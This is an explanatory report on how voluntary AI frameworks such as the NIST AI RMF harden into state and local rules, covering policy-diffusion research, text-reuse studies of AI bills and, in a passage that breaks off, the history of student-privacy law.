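# How voluntary AI risk frameworks become binding state and local rules

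## Voluntary frameworks, binding rules and how policies spread between states

A good part of United States law on artificial intelligence (AI) began as voluntary frameworks, which are sets of recommended practices published by federal agencies, companies or non-profits. Later, a state legislature, a regulator or a school board writes some of those practices into a binding rule. This process, in which a recommended practice gains legal force in whole or in part, is called hardening.

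States sometimes borrow only a phrase from a voluntary framework. In January 2023 the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal standards agency, published its *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023), which describes an AI system as "an engineered or machine-based system" that generates outputs such as predictions or decisions. In September 2024 California enacted AB 2885, which gives several parts of the state's code a single definition of AI. That definition opens with the same words, according to *California (2024) AB 2885 (Artificial Intelligence)* (2024), an entry in AGORA, a public archive of AI laws. In *AB 2885* (2024), an analysis for an April hearing of the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, legislative staff traced most of the definition to the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development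 (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, and wrote that the bill seemed to take "engineered or" from NIST. They approved of the addition because researchers had begun to compute with living tissue instead of silicon, and a definition limited to machines might one day miss such systems.

California reused the definition in SB 53, its 2025 law on developers of the most powerful AI models (also in AGORA as *California SB 53*, 2025). New York adopted it when it rewrote its own law for the same companies, the New York Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*. But a definition only determines which systems a law covers, so having this one in California's code doesn't require anyone to manage risk the way NIST recommends.

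### What the NIST framework contains

In the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020, Congress told NIST to write the framework. NIST held three workshops, took comments on a concept paper and two drafts, and released it on January 26, 2023. The first half explains how to think about AI risk and lists the traits of a trustworthy system (valid and reliable, safe, secure, accountable, explainable, protective of privacy, and fair). The second half, the Core, sorts the work of managing AI risk into four functions.

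GOVERN covers the whole organization, including its policies, its training and who is responsible for each decision. Under MAP, staff record what a particular system is for, where it will be used and by whom, which laws apply and what harm its errors could cause. They should then know enough to decide whether to go ahead with it. Under MEASURE, they test for and track the risks identified under MAP. Under MANAGE, the organization decides which risks to treat first and how it will respond when something goes wrong. NIST divides each function into numbered categories and subcategories. GOVERN 1.6, for instance, begins "Mechanisms are in place to inventory AI systems", and under GOVERN 2.3 executives take responsibility for decisions about AI risk.

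NIST released a companion document, the Generative AI Profile, on July 26, 2024, according to its *AI Risk Management Framework* page. The profile applies the four functions to systems that produce text, images and other content, and suggests actions for the risks particular to those systems.

NIST does not license or inspect AI companies, and it wrote the framework for voluntary use. It therefore set no risk tolerance, meaning the amount of risk an organization is prepared to bear, and left each organization to choose its own. It warned that the actions "do not constitute a checklist" and invited users to pick the categories that suited their resources. A subcategory such as GOVERN 1.6 describes an outcome but does not specify who must achieve it, by when, or who checks. Legislators who want to turn it into law have to decide these things themselves, which is one reason two states can cite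 the same document and impose quite different duties.

The framework was also untested when states began to borrow from it. In 2023 NIST listed evaluations of its effectiveness among future activities and said that a risk management framework might not yet be readily applicable in some contexts. The text is also being revised. In its July 2025 AI Action Plan, the White House told NIST to remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change, according to NIST's *AI RMF 1.0* page, and a new version was in progress in mid-2026. A state can give an outside document legal effect by naming it in a statute, which lawyers call incorporation by reference. If a statute names the AI RMF, someone eventually has to decide whether the law means the 2023 text or whatever version NIST publishes next.

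### Who makes rules below the federal level

State legislatures pass statutes, and governors sign or veto them. State attorneys general enforce many of those statutes and can often use older consumer protection law to bring a case over an AI product, even without an AI statute. Insurance commissioners license and examine insurers and issue bulletins explaining how they interpret existing law. State education departments publish guidance for school districts and set requirements when the legislature tells them to. School boards adopt policies for teachers and pupils, and their districts sign contracts with software vendors.

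States sometimes assign AI oversight to an agency that outsiders wouldn't expect. New York chose its Department of Financial Services, which regulates banking and insurance, to oversee the developers of the largest AI models. According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), the department has broad powers to write and enforce rules.

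### The forms that hardening takes

A public body that adopts a voluntary framework can give it more or less force. Rafal Fryc's *Incentives or Obligations?*, written for the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank, compares five states whose AI laws refer to outside standards and finds a different approach in almost every one. Including the ways courts and contracts use frameworks, there are six forms of adoption, listed here in rough order from weakest to strongest.

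| Form | What happens to the framework | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence of reasonable care | A court consults it when deciding whether a defendant was careless | Negligence suits |
| Duty to disclose | A company must publish how it deals with outside standards | Large AI developers in California and New York |
| Safe harbor | A company that follows it gains protection from liability | Texas |
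| Duty to consider | A company must take it into account when writing its own risk plan | Montana, for AI in critical infrastructure |
| Mandate | A company must run a risk program that aligns with it or with an equivalent | Colorado's 2024 act, since repealed |
| Contract term | A buyer writes the practice into a contract, and the seller owes it | School districts and software vendors |

The order is open to argument. Disclosure is compulsory and a safe harbor is optional, so a ranking based strictly on obligation would put disclosure higher. The table puts the safe harbor higher because it gives a company a reason to follow the framework's content, while a company that must disclose could in principle report that it makes little use of outside standards. Contract terms fit the scale worst. They bind only the parties who sign, but they can specify a practice in far more detail than a statute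 usually does, and the buyer can enforce them without waiting for a prosecutor. They may also matter more than their low profile suggests. *The soft-law governance of digital ecosystems*, a comparison of the United States and Israel in the *Journal of Cyber Policy*, counts procurement among the main drivers of the American approach to AI.

Industry standards can help show whether a defendant took reasonable care, even if no legislature has adopted them. In a negligence case, the plaintiff has to show that the defendant took less care than a reasonable person would have, and courts let both sides cite such standards. Fryc quotes a South Carolina appeals court, which said in a suit over a child's injury on a school playground that industry standards are "often highly probative when defining a standard of care". Fryc also writes that courts already use frameworks like NIST's in this way, but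 the rulings cited in support date from 2000 and 2012, and the later one concerned a cruise line. Courts could plausibly treat the AI RMF as they treat playground guidelines, but those cases do not show a judge doing so. Following a standard does not always protect a defendant either. Fryc lists cases in which manufacturers met industry standards and still faced punitive damages because they knew of a remaining danger and did nothing about it.

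Safe harbors differ in who has to prove what. With an affirmative defense, the defendant defeats the claim by proving that it followed the framework. With a rebuttable presumption, the court assumes that the defendant complied until the other side proves otherwise. Washington's HB 2157, one of the 2026 bills in Fryc's survey, would give this kind of presumption to companies that conform to the NIST framework or a comparable standard. The burden of proof could well decide cases involving the AI RMF, because its actions are not a checklist and a court has no obvious point at which to say that a company has complied.

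### Guidance that binds in practice

Some advice gains force without taking any of these forms. Federal agencies publish a lot of guidance, which tells the public how they read the law and how they plan to use their discretion. An agency can issue guidance far more easily than a regulation because it can skip formal public notice and comment. In exchange, guidance is supposed to leave both the agency and the public free to depart from it. Critics have long complained that agencies apply guidance rigidly, leaving companies little choice but to obey.

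Nicholas Parrillo, a law professor at Yale, tested the complaint by interviewing 135 people for a study that became *Federal Agency Guidance and the Power to Bind* (2019). He told Congress in 2018 that the interviewees came from agencies, industries and non-governmental organizations. He attributes much of the pressure to follow guidance to the regulated company's position. A manufacturer that needs an agency's approval before it can sell a product will do what the guidance recommends, because arguing about the guidance's legal status could delay approval by months. So will a company that deals with the same officials year after year, or one that a mere accusation would ruin. Agencies also have reason to be rigid, because an official who lets one company depart from the guidance can expect its competitors to ask for the same treatment or complain of favoritism.

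Interviews are good evidence of how the pressure works but weaker evidence of how often it does, and Parrillo's subjects dealt with federal agencies, not state ones. Still, the conditions he describes are easy to find in the states, where an insurer answers to a commissioner who examines its books and a school district depends on its education department. NIST approves nothing and inspects no AI company, so the AI RMF exerts little pressure of this kind by itself. The pressure starts when an agency with power over the organizations it advises repeats NIST's advice in its own guidance. The advice can then begin to bind before any legislature has voted.

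### Four reasons to copy a neighbor

Voluntary frameworks become binding in one state or city at a time, but the resulting rules usually spread to others. Political scientists call it policy diffusion when one government's choice of a policy affects whether others adopt it. *The Mechanisms of Policy Diffusion* (Shipan and Volden, 2008), the best-known attempt to separate the causes of diffusion, tracked smoking restrictions in the 675 largest US cities between 1975 and 2000 and distinguished four mechanisms.

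In learning, officials look at what a policy did elsewhere and adopt it if it worked. Shipan and Volden compare this to seeing someone touch a hot burner and keeping one's own hand away. In economic competition, officials consider how adoption would affect the local economy, given what neighboring governments have done. A town that bans smoking in its restaurants may lose diners to the next town, but this worry disappears once the next town has a ban too. Competition can also favor adoption, for example when governments gain from uniform infrastructure.

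To an observer, imitation looks like learning, but the imitating government wants to resemble another government and pays no attention to the policy's results. A small city may adopt a rule from a large, admired city simply to be associated with it. Finally, coercion comes from a government with some power over the adopter. The federal government, for example, pushed states to raise their drinking ages by threatening to withhold highway money. A state can also preempt its cities, forbidding them to legislate on a subject at all.

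Shipan and Volden found signs of all four mechanisms in the smoking data. The effect of imitation faded soon after the larger city had acted, and large cities relied on imitation less than small ones did. Gilardi (2016) reports a consensus among diffusion scholars on learning, emulation (another word for imitation) and competition, but leaves out coercion. That makes some sense, since a government that gives in to a threat isn't really following another government's example.

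### Why copying does not prove learning

The mechanisms matter because some lead to better law than others. A rule that spreads because officials watched it work is more likely to be good than one that spreads because California passed it first. In either case, the second state ends up with the first state's text. Shipan and Volden describe the same problem in their own field. Learning, competition and imitation typically all make a city more likely to adopt a policy once its neighbors have, so finding that cities follow their neighbors does not show why they do.

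Their measure of learning was itself a stand-in. They used the share of a state's population already living under a local smoking rule, which shows how much opportunity officials had to learn and not whether they took it. Shipan and Volden defended this on the ground that smoking laws had a clear record: health research showed that they worked, and cities rarely repealed them. Without such a record, they wrote, it would be harder to tell what cities learn from one another. AI rules do not have one yet. Studies of their spread are also early snapshots of the kind whose results can change as more states act, a caution that Mallinson and Jansa (2025) raise in *When Is the Right Time to Do a Policy Diffusion Study?*

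When Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025, she had already agreed with the legislature to bring it closer to California's SB 53, whose main duties did not take effect until January 2026. She could not have learned how those duties worked in practice, because nobody had yet had to comply with them. She could have learned something about the law's politics, for instance that a governor could sign such a law and survive the industry's reaction. Competition may explain the choice better, because a company that already has to meet California's terms can meet matching terms in New York at little extra cost. According to *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* by MultiState, a firm that tracks state legislation, Hochul reportedly threatened a veto unless the legislature replaced its own text with California's, which sounds more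 like bargaining than learning from results.

Similar text does not prove that one state looked at another. Gilardi separates diffusion from convergence, in which policies grow more alike for whatever reason. Two legislatures may have drawn on the same source. The California committee that analyzed AB 2885 listed other AI bills from the same session, and at least half a dozen defined AI in nearly identical words, as a machine-based system that pursues "a given set of human-defined objectives". Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who sponsored AB 2885, used that wording in another bill. The wording matches the definition in the 2020 federal act that directed NIST to write its framework. Text-comparison software would flag heavy copying between every pair of those bills, although each drafter could have gone separately to the federal text. NIST adapted its own definition from the OECD and an international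 technical standard.

### Spread between levels of government

Policies also spread between levels of government, for example from cities to their state or from a federal agency to the states. This is called vertical diffusion. *Bottom-Up Federalism* (Shipan and Volden, 2006) examined whether local smoking bans made a statewide ban more or less likely. Local bans could create a snowball effect, with each city adding momentum for a statewide ban. They could also create a pressure valve effect, because once the keenest cities have their own bans, fewer people press the state for one. The snowball effect appeared in states with professional legislatures and strong health advocates, according to a summary from the Ford School of Public Policy, *Health policy diffusion both horizontal and vertical*.

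An impending state ban on local rules can prompt localities to pass more of them. Many states, at the urging of the tobacco industry, barred their cities from passing smoking laws. North Carolina delayed its ban and let stand any local rule passed within three months. Shipan and Volden report, from earlier research, that localities passed 89 new rules in that window, compared with 16 in all the years before.

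The NIST framework is also spreading vertically, but its spread does not look much like coercion or learning from earlier adopters. NIST attached no money to the AI RMF and no penalty for ignoring it. NIST also never enacted anything, so a state that borrows from it is not watching an earlier adopter. The framework gives legislative drafters a public text that carries a federal agency's name, has already been through several rounds of comment, and was written with help from the industry that the new law will cover.

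### Reinvention

Governments rarely copy a policy without changing it. Henry Glick and Scott Hays (1991) used the word "reinvention" for the changes that adopters make to a policy as it spreads. They studied living wills, documents in which people refuse in advance certain treatment at the end of life. California passed the first living will law in 1976. Other states adopted the idea but changed the conditions under which a living will was valid, so a map showing only which states had a law would leave out those differences, which mattered to dying patients.

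AB 2885 shows reinvention within a single sentence. The OECD's definition gives examples of what AI systems produce, such as predictions, content, recommendations and decisions, while California's refers only to outputs. California's version keeps the OECD's point that systems vary in autonomy, which the committee restored by amendment, but omits that they also vary in how much they adapt after release. It also adds the two words from NIST. Such edits would be a matter of taste in a framework, but in a statute they can determine whether the law covers a given product.

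When a rule draws on outside standards, the first thing to check is usually the verb that says what companies must do with them. California requires large developers to describe how they approach national and international standards, and Montana requires companies that run AI in critical infrastructure to consider such standards. Colorado's original act told deployers, the organizations that use an AI system on other people, to align with the NIST framework or a similar one. The three laws draw on heavily overlapping documents, but a company that had read them and changed nothing could perhaps have satisfied California's law and would have violated Colorado's.

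## How researchers measure the spread of laws, and what they find for AI bills

Political scientists study the spread of laws mainly in two ways. They use adoption dates to test whether a state becomes more likely to adopt a policy once others have, and they compare the texts of bills to find borrowed passages. Both methods are older than AI law. The first is unreliable when few states have acted, which is a problem for the earliest research on AI laws.

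### Event history analysis

Frances Stokes Berry and William Berry brought the timing method into the field in 1990 with a study of state lotteries. Earlier researchers had usually explained adoption either by conditions inside a state or by what its neighbors did. To test both at once, Berry and Berry used event history analysis, which estimates the chance that a state adopts a policy in a given year if it has not already done so.

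The data consist of state-years. Each state gets one row per year, starting in the year when the first state adopted. The row contains a 0 if the state did not adopt that year and a 1 if it did, alongside facts about the state such as its income, its governing party and how many of its neighbors have acted. Once a state adopts, it leaves the data. The states that remain in a given year are the risk set, and the hazard is the probability that a state in the risk set adopts that year. Here is an invented policy spreading among ten states:

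| Year | States at risk | Adoptions | Hazard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 1 | 0.10 |
| 2 | 9 | 1 | 0.11 |
| 3 | 8 | 2 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 6 | 2 | 0.33 |

That makes 33 state-years and six adoptions. Suppose that in 12 of the state-years the state already had an adopting neighbor, and that four of the six adoptions happened in those 12. The odds of adoption (adoptions divided by non-adoptions) were then 4 to 8, or 0.5, with an adopting neighbor, and 2 to 19, or about 0.105, in the other 21 state-years. The odds were therefore 4.75 times as high with an adopting neighbor.

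Researchers usually get this figure from a logit model, which expresses the logarithm of the odds as a sum:

$\ln\frac{h}{1-h} = a + bN$

Here *h* is the hazard, and *N* is 1 if a neighbor has adopted and 0 if not. In the example, *a* is ln(2/19), or −2.25, and *b* is ln(4.75), or 1.56. A real model adds a term for each other factor, so *b* measures the effect of a neighbor's adoption with those factors held constant.

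Time has to be one of those factors, because the hazard in the table and the number of states with an adopting neighbor both rise every year. The same pattern would appear if a policy were becoming popular everywhere at once, with no state watching any other. Researchers therefore include the number of years since the first adoption. But no extra term can make up for having only six adoptions. If one of the four states that had an adopting neighbor had adopted without one, the ratio would fall from 4.75 to about 2.4.

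Four of the ten invented states had not adopted by the end of year 4. Statisticians call such cases right-censored, because observation stops before the event, if it ever happens. The method still uses these states, since each contributes a 0 for every year it did not adopt. Berry and Berry studied state lotteries from 1964 to 1986, by which time 27 states had them, and found that neighbors' lotteries, electoral politics and poor state finances all predicted adoption. By 2013, 44 states had lotteries, but the data through 1986 can't show whether the 17 later states acted for the same reasons as the first 27.

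The basic design also treats each state as a separate case and represents its neighbors with a single variable. To see whom a state follows, some researchers use dyadic models, in which each row is a pair of states in a given year. The outcome is 1 if state B's policy moved toward state A's. Fifty states make 2,450 ordered pairs a year, and researchers leave out pairs in which neither state has the policy, since there is nothing to follow. This design can capture partial resemblance. Craig Volden, for instance, coded six features of each state's children's health insurance program. But dyadic models can't tell diffusion from convergence when two states draw on the same federal document.

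The basic design, which compares states that have been exposed to something with states that have not, is also hard to apply to federal frameworks. The NIST framework became available to every state on the same day, so its influence is hard to separate from everything else that changed in 2023. Spread from cities to states is easier to study because states differ in how many local rules they have. In Shipan and Volden's study of smoking bans, a positive coefficient on local bans would indicate the snowball effect, and a negative one would indicate the pressure valve effect.

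### How much an early answer can change

Mallinson and Jansa measured how much the results of event history analysis change as more states adopt a policy. From a public database, they took all 83 state policies that began to spread in 1964 or later and that at least 42 states had adopted, on subjects ranging from abortion restrictions to identity theft. For each policy, they fitted a model to the first years of adoption, extended the data to the next year in which any state adopted, refitted the model, and repeated this to the end of the record. For lotteries, the first model covered the five states that had adopted by 1973, the second added Maine in 1974, and the last ran to 2013.

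Mallinson and Jansa concentrated on two predictors that researchers commonly read as signs of diffusion. One is the share of a state's neighbors that have adopted the policy. With fewer than about 20 adopters, the estimated effect of neighbors swung widely, in five cases to a coefficient of around −100, a sign that the model had almost no data to estimate from. Beyond about 20 adopters, the estimate levelled off. Statistical significance did not settle in the same way, and they write that their expectation that it would "proved to be completely wrong".

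For 61 of the 83 policies, the neighbor effect was not significant at any stage. Among the other 22, the pattern varied. Lotteries were the clearest example of a neighbor effect. It was significant from the second model onward, with a coefficient of about 3, so a state surrounded by lottery states had roughly 20 times the odds of adopting a lottery as a state with no lottery next door. For tougher shoplifting penalties, the effect was significant only in the second model and then disappeared. For laws protecting victims of sex crimes during trials, it was not significant with 30 adopters, became significant, lost significance at 40, and regained it at 48.

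The other predictor is relative ideology, meaning how close a state's politics are to those of earlier adopters. For laws against hazing, it was significant only while between 16 and 19 states had adopted them. A researcher who published at that point could have reported that hazing laws spread among like-minded states. Similarly, Mallinson and a co-author reported in 2018 that medical marijuana laws spread along ideological lines, but the pattern disappeared when they added later adopters.

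Some of this instability may come from the test. Mallinson and Jansa used one generic set of variables for every policy, and they warn against treating any single model as a finding about hazing or shoplifting laws. A model that a specialist designed for one policy might give more stable results. However, Mallinson and Jansa got very similar results with a different type of model.

Their sample also has a weakness found in most of the field, pro-innovation bias. Scholars mostly study policies that many states adopted, so they know less about why other policies stop spreading. The sample includes only policies with 42 or more adopters, so it leaves out cases like the Health Care Compact, a 2010s proposal for states to take over health policy from Congress. The compact had four adopters, all conservative states, when one team studied it.

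Waiting until a policy has finished spreading would make this bias worse, and Mallinson and Jansa name AI as an area that scholars should study from the start. But they object to drawing general conclusions from early data. The papers they review for journals sometimes include only 8 to 12 adoptions. A study with so few may show how the first states to adopt a policy differed from the rest, but it is weak evidence about why the policy spreads.

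### Comparing the wording of bills

Timing shows nothing about what a law contains. For that, researchers measure text reuse, the wording that documents share. Take two invented clauses:

- "A deployer shall adopt a risk policy that aligns with the national framework."
- "A deployer shall adopt a risk policy that considers the national framework."

One approach is to cut each clause into overlapping runs of three words and count the runs they share. The first clause has 11 runs, the second has 10, and they share 7. Jaccard similarity is the number of shared runs divided by the number of distinct runs across both clauses, here 7/14, or 0.5. With runs of five words, it is 4/13, or 0.31. Longer runs make the test stricter because one changed word breaks every run that contains it. Researchers often report results for several lengths. *U.S. State Guidance on AI in K-12 Education* (2026), for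 example, uses runs of five, eight and ten words.

Local alignment handles small edits better. Two scientists developed the usual version in 1981 to match genetic sequences. The program looks for the stretch of text where the two documents score highest. Suppose it adds 3 points for each matching word, and subtracts 2 for a mismatch and 3 for a gap, where one text has an extra word. The first eight words of the clauses score 24. Continuing past them subtracts 5 points, for "aligns" against "considers" and for the extra "with", but "the national framework" then adds 9. The total is 28, so the program keeps the longer stretch. Whenever the running score would drop below zero, the program resets it to zero and can start again at the next match, so it can find one borrowed paragraph inside two otherwise unrelated bills.

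Cosine similarity ignores word order altogether. It compares how often each word appears in the two texts, and it gives these clauses about 0.90.

The same two sentences are thus 31, 50 or 90 percent alike, depending on the measure. None of these numbers reflects the legal difference between aligning with a framework and only considering it. Researchers can use high scores to choose which bills to compare, but they still have to read the bills themselves.

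Legislative boilerplate can also make bills look more alike than their policies are. In *Text as Policy*, Linder, Desmarais and colleagues (2018) give the example of an Alaska bill and a North Carolina bill that share the phrases "is amended by adding" and "compact for a balanced budget". Only the second phrase concerns the policy. To correct for this, they compared each matching passage with 1,000 others chosen at random and gave it a lower score the more it resembled them.

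They applied the method to about 500,000 state bills from 2008 to 2015, comparing each with the 500 that looked most similar. Of roughly 225 million pairs, about 1.3 million (0.6 percent) scored above 100, which requires at least 34 matching words. Substantial overlap between bills is therefore rare in any field, and low figures for AI need to be compared with that rate.

Two bills with a high score usually did cover the same policy. Scores were also higher on average between states that earlier research had linked as leader and follower. However, the method misses cases where states write the same policy in their own words. Linder and colleagues also found that, among pairs of bills from different states, 0.66 percent of Republican pairs scored above 100, compared with 0.43 percent of Democratic pairs.

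### Who copies, and from whom

Alexander Hertel-Fernandez and others had already noticed that some legislatures copy text while others rework it. *Copy and Paste Lawmaking* (Hansen, Jansa and Gray, 2018) tried to explain the difference using nearly 400 bills on 12 policies that spread between 1982 and 2014. It scored each new law from 0 to 100 by its cosine similarity to the most similar earlier law. For example, Indiana's law on leaving newborns safely with the authorities scored 71 against a Texas law from a year earlier. Indiana kept much of the Texas wording but lowered the age limit and protected the identity of the person who leaves the child.

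Legislatures with short sessions, low pay and few staff copied more. The model predicted a score about 21 points lower for California, which has the most professional legislature, than for New Hampshire, which has the least. Spending on staff looked like the main reason, but that result did not hold under a second statistical method, and the three scholars call their evidence on this inconclusive. Two of them later found an exception that bears on AI. In *Complexity, Resources and Text Borrowing in State Legislatures*, Hansen and Jansa (2021) studied 18 policies and found that states rework complex ones more than simple ones. Legislatures with few resources rewrote the complex policies about as much as those with many.

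Copied text often comes from interest groups, which write model bills that spare sponsors the work of drafting. In a 2015 post for the London School of Economics (LSE), Kristin Garrett and Joshua Jansa reported that on two issues legislators had drawn on these models more than on other states' laws. States where legislators do this are poor examples of the "laboratories" that learn from each other's experiments.

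Copying can introduce errors into bills. A Missouri governor once vetoed a bill because it cited the wrong federal statute, an error that legislators had copied from a model bill by the American Legislative Exchange Council (ALEC), a conservative group that drafts bills for state legislators. Jansa also linked copying to worse results in organ donor registration, telling Route Fifty for *The Problem With Copycat Legislation* (2022) that he saw "about a 12% reduction in success." The copied text may not be the cause, because legislatures that copy tend to have fewer resources, and their states may also have less capacity to run a donor program well.

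### The first studies of AI bills

The main event history study of AI laws is *Investigating the politics and content of US State artificial intelligence legislation* (Parinandi, Crosson and colleagues, 2024). Its data run from 2017 to August 2022, ending before ChatGPT was released and before NIST finished its framework. The study counted 181 AI bills from 2018 on, of which 27 became law. *Regulating AI* (2026) counts more than 131 AI laws that states had enacted by 2024.

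States were less likely to adopt a first AI law when unemployment or inflation was high. Parinandi and colleagues suggest that legislators did not want to seem careless about jobs. States with larger economies and states under full Democratic control were somewhat more likely to adopt, but these results met only a looser standard of statistical significance. Adoption by neighboring or ideologically similar states made no significant difference.

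The study can't support the conclusion that AI laws do not spread from state to state. Some states, such as Illinois, passed more than one of the 27 laws, so there were fewer than 27 first adoptions. Mallinson and Jansa found that neighbor effects fluctuated below a similar number of adoptions. Most of the policies they tested never showed a significant neighbor effect either, though all of those policies had reached at least 42 states.

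The inflation result deserves even more caution. Parinandi and colleagues used the national rate, which is the same for every state in a given year, so six years of data contain only six values. Any other nationwide change in those years could produce the same pattern. Their outcome variable is also broad, counting Delaware's instruction to its agencies to plan for job losses as the same kind of event as Colorado's ban on discriminatory insurance algorithms.

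An analysis of more than 1,700 individual votes from 32 roll calls found that Democrats and liberals were more likely to support bills that protected consumers from AI. It found no clear partisan split on the remaining bills, most of which were about economic development.

Researchers who compare wording have found little copying so far. *Using AI to Make Sense of AI Policy* (Pham, Radiya-Dixit and colleagues, 2025), a joint project of the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) and Brown University, compared 1,804 AI bills introduced between January 2023 and mid-April 2025 with three model bills. Of the 1,804 bills, 1,564 were state bills and the rest were in Congress. One model bill, obtained by reporters, reportedly came from Workday, a large human resources company. The Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law published another in December 2023, and ALEC finished the third in August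 2024.

A bill counted as highly similar to the model if at least ten of the model's sentences, each at least ten words long, had a match of 80 percent or better in the bill. The two invented clauses above would easily pass that test.

| Model bill | Similar bills, 2023 | 2024 | 2025, to mid-April |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lawyers' Committee | 4 | 3 | 5 |
| Workday | 3 | 5 | 1 |
| ALEC | 0 | 2 | 2 |

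At most 25 of the 1,804 bills, or about 1.4 percent, matched any of the three models. Five of the twelve that resembled the Lawyers' Committee text were in Congress. One of them, the AI Civil Rights Act of 2024, followed the model almost sentence by sentence but left out its section on data security. The ACLU had endorsed that bill, so it was not a neutral observer, although the counting rule was the same for all three models.

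Pham and colleagues suggest that press coverage and opposition may explain the drop in Workday matches in 2025. The early cut-off can't be the whole reason, because the Lawyers' Committee model had five matches in the same months. Four bills from 2023 are harder to explain because they resemble a model published that December. They could hardly have copied it unless their sponsors rewrote them later. More likely, the model's drafters borrowed from existing bills, or everyone drew on the same older text. A match with a model bill therefore does not show which document came first.

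The low total also leaves out any copying between states that did not involve one of these three texts. Kim looked for such copying in her doctoral dissertation, *Artificial Intelligence Policy under Uncertainty* (2025), by comparing more than 600 state AI bills from 2017 to 2025 with one another. She found that much of the similarity was within states, where legislators reintroduced failed bills in the next session or filed duplicates in the same one. Bills in different states sometimes sounded alike, but reuse of text across states and sessions was limited.

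A 2026 conference paper, *Patterns of Textual Similarity in U.S. State AI Legislation*, describes a collection of the same size and period and also finds that copying between states is rare and consists mostly of definitions. The two studies probably use the same data, so they should count as one piece of evidence. The result is plausible given Hansen and Jansa's work, since AI regulation is among the most complex subjects of state legislation.

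Copying can be rare among AI bills and still shape the few laws that matter most to the largest companies. In July 2026 Illinois enacted a safety law for AI developers. *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation* (2026), a commentary by the GW Regulatory Studies Center, calls it the third part of what looks like a deliberately coordinated set of laws. Kim finished her dissertation in August 2025, before New York or Illinois had enacted their laws. Even if all three laws were perfectly coordinated, they would barely affect a count of bills, since states have introduced nearly 1,200 and enacted 150, according to the same commentary.

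### Different counts of different things

Studies of AI legislation also use different definitions of an AI bill. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The State of State AI 2025* (2025) included only bills likely to affect how private companies build or use AI, and counted 210 that year. Other trackers counted more than 1,000. Langehennig and Roney (2026), in *Regulate, Promote, or Study?*, searched about 1.45 million state bills and identified 3,124 on AI.

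They then used a language model, with human checks, to sort the bills by what they would do. Regulatory bills made up 61.7 percent. One in four bills was purely procedural, meaning it would set up a task force or commission a study without changing anyone's obligations. Pham and colleagues, using a different method, similarly found that about 30 percent of their bills dealt with task forces. A map that shades states by number of AI bills therefore includes many bills that could never bind a company.

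Counting laws also favors states that split their legislation into many laws. *How different states are approaching AI*, from the Brookings Institution, a think tank, contrasts Colorado, which passed one wide-ranging law in 2024, with California, which passed many narrow ones that year on subjects such as election deepfakes and digital replicas of performers. A simple count ranks California far ahead, regardless of what the laws require.

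Differences like these explain most of the apparent conflicts about which states lead. In *Why AI policy thrives in some states and fades in others*, also for Brookings, Denford, Dawson and colleagues (2026) found that younger, wealthier and Democratic-leaning states are the most active. Parinandi and colleagues found that states with larger economies were more likely to adopt, but in Kim's data, bills were less likely to pass in states with a larger economy or a better-educated population.

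All three studies can be right because they ask different questions. Denford and colleagues asked which states propose AI bills, Parinandi and colleagues asked when a state first adopts one, and Kim asked whether a given bill passes. New York had 176 bills in the ACLU collection, more than any other state. A legislature with that many can enact more AI laws than its neighbors and still reject a larger share. The findings roughly agree on party politics, since Kim also found that bills passed less often in states with a higher Republican vote for president. Her strongest political predictor of passage was having a sponsor from the party that controlled both the legislature and the governor's office.

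These studies are of little help in tracing voluntary frameworks. The text researchers compared bills with other bills or with model bills, which are already written as legislation. The NIST framework is not, so a drafter who turns one of its outcomes into a duty has to rewrite the sentence. A statute that only names the framework shares just the title with it, which is far too little text to meet any threshold in use, even if the statute makes the whole document count in court. To find that kind of borrowing, someone has to read the statute alongside its source and follow the drafts in between.

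## Student privacy: the 2014 industry pledge and the California law other states copied

Student privacy is an older case than AI, and most of the copying between states is over. In 2014 California passed the Student Online Personal Information Protection Act (SOPIPA), which limits what education technology companies may do with pupils' data. The same year a think tank and a trade group published the Student Privacy Pledge, a set of voluntary promises on the same subject. More than half the states now have similar laws. The dates do not fit an account in which the pledge became law, and the wording of the statutes suggests a more complicated history.

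### inBloom and the gap in federal law

inBloom was a non-profit that set out in 2013, with about $100 million in foundation money, most of it from the Gates Foundation, to keep pupils' records for states and school districts in one shared cloud system. Software companies that a district approved could then draw on the records without building a separate connection to every school system. Parents objected to how much sensitive information the system would hold and how many companies might reach it, and states dropped out one after another. In spring 2014 New York barred its education department from giving identifiable student data to a service of this kind, and in April inBloom announced that it would close.

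*Student Data Privacy Legislation* (2015), a review by the Data Quality Campaign, a non-profit that promotes the use of education data, lists contracts with inBloom among the situations that made state officials feel they had to act. It also mentions new standardized tests and wider unease about data collection by organizations from the National Security Agency to the retailer Target.

inBloom's closure did nothing about the law. The main federal statute on school records, the Family Educational Rights and Privacy Act (FERPA) of 1974, generally requires schools to get a parent's written consent before releasing identifiable information from a pupil's record. It binds schools, not the companies they hire. California legislators raised this problem in hearings on SOPIPA, according to AALRR, a California law firm. FERPA is also vague about newer kinds of data. Joel Reidenberg, a law professor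 at Fordham University, told the reporter Breitenbach (2016), for *States scramble to protect student data and privacy*, that it was not clear whether a record of what a child eats at school would count.

Schools could have closed the gap in their contracts, but Reidenberg's center at Fordham found in 2013 that fewer than 7 percent of school systems' contracts for cloud services restricted the sale or marketing of student data. In *Ed-Tech Industry Weighs Impact of New Data-Privacy Laws*, Herold (2014) reported that Google had acknowledged scanning pupils' messages in its email service for schools, partly for targeted advertising. Google later stopped using the messages for ads.

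### Two templates

By the end of 2014 legislators could choose between two templates. The older was Oklahoma's Student Data Accessibility, Transparency and Accountability Act, passed in 2013 and supported by the conservative group ALEC. It governs public agencies and affects companies only through the privacy terms in their contracts. The state board of education must publish an inventory of the data it collects, write a security plan and report every year to the governor and legislature. Releases of student data need state approval, and the state may release only aggregated data that does not identify a pupil.

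John Goedde, the state senator who sponsored Idaho's version, explained this design to Herold. Companies that work with schools are generally working for a state or a district, he said, so the public body should carry the responsibility. That argument is reasonable if the public body writes careful contracts, but Reidenberg's study suggests it usually didn't.

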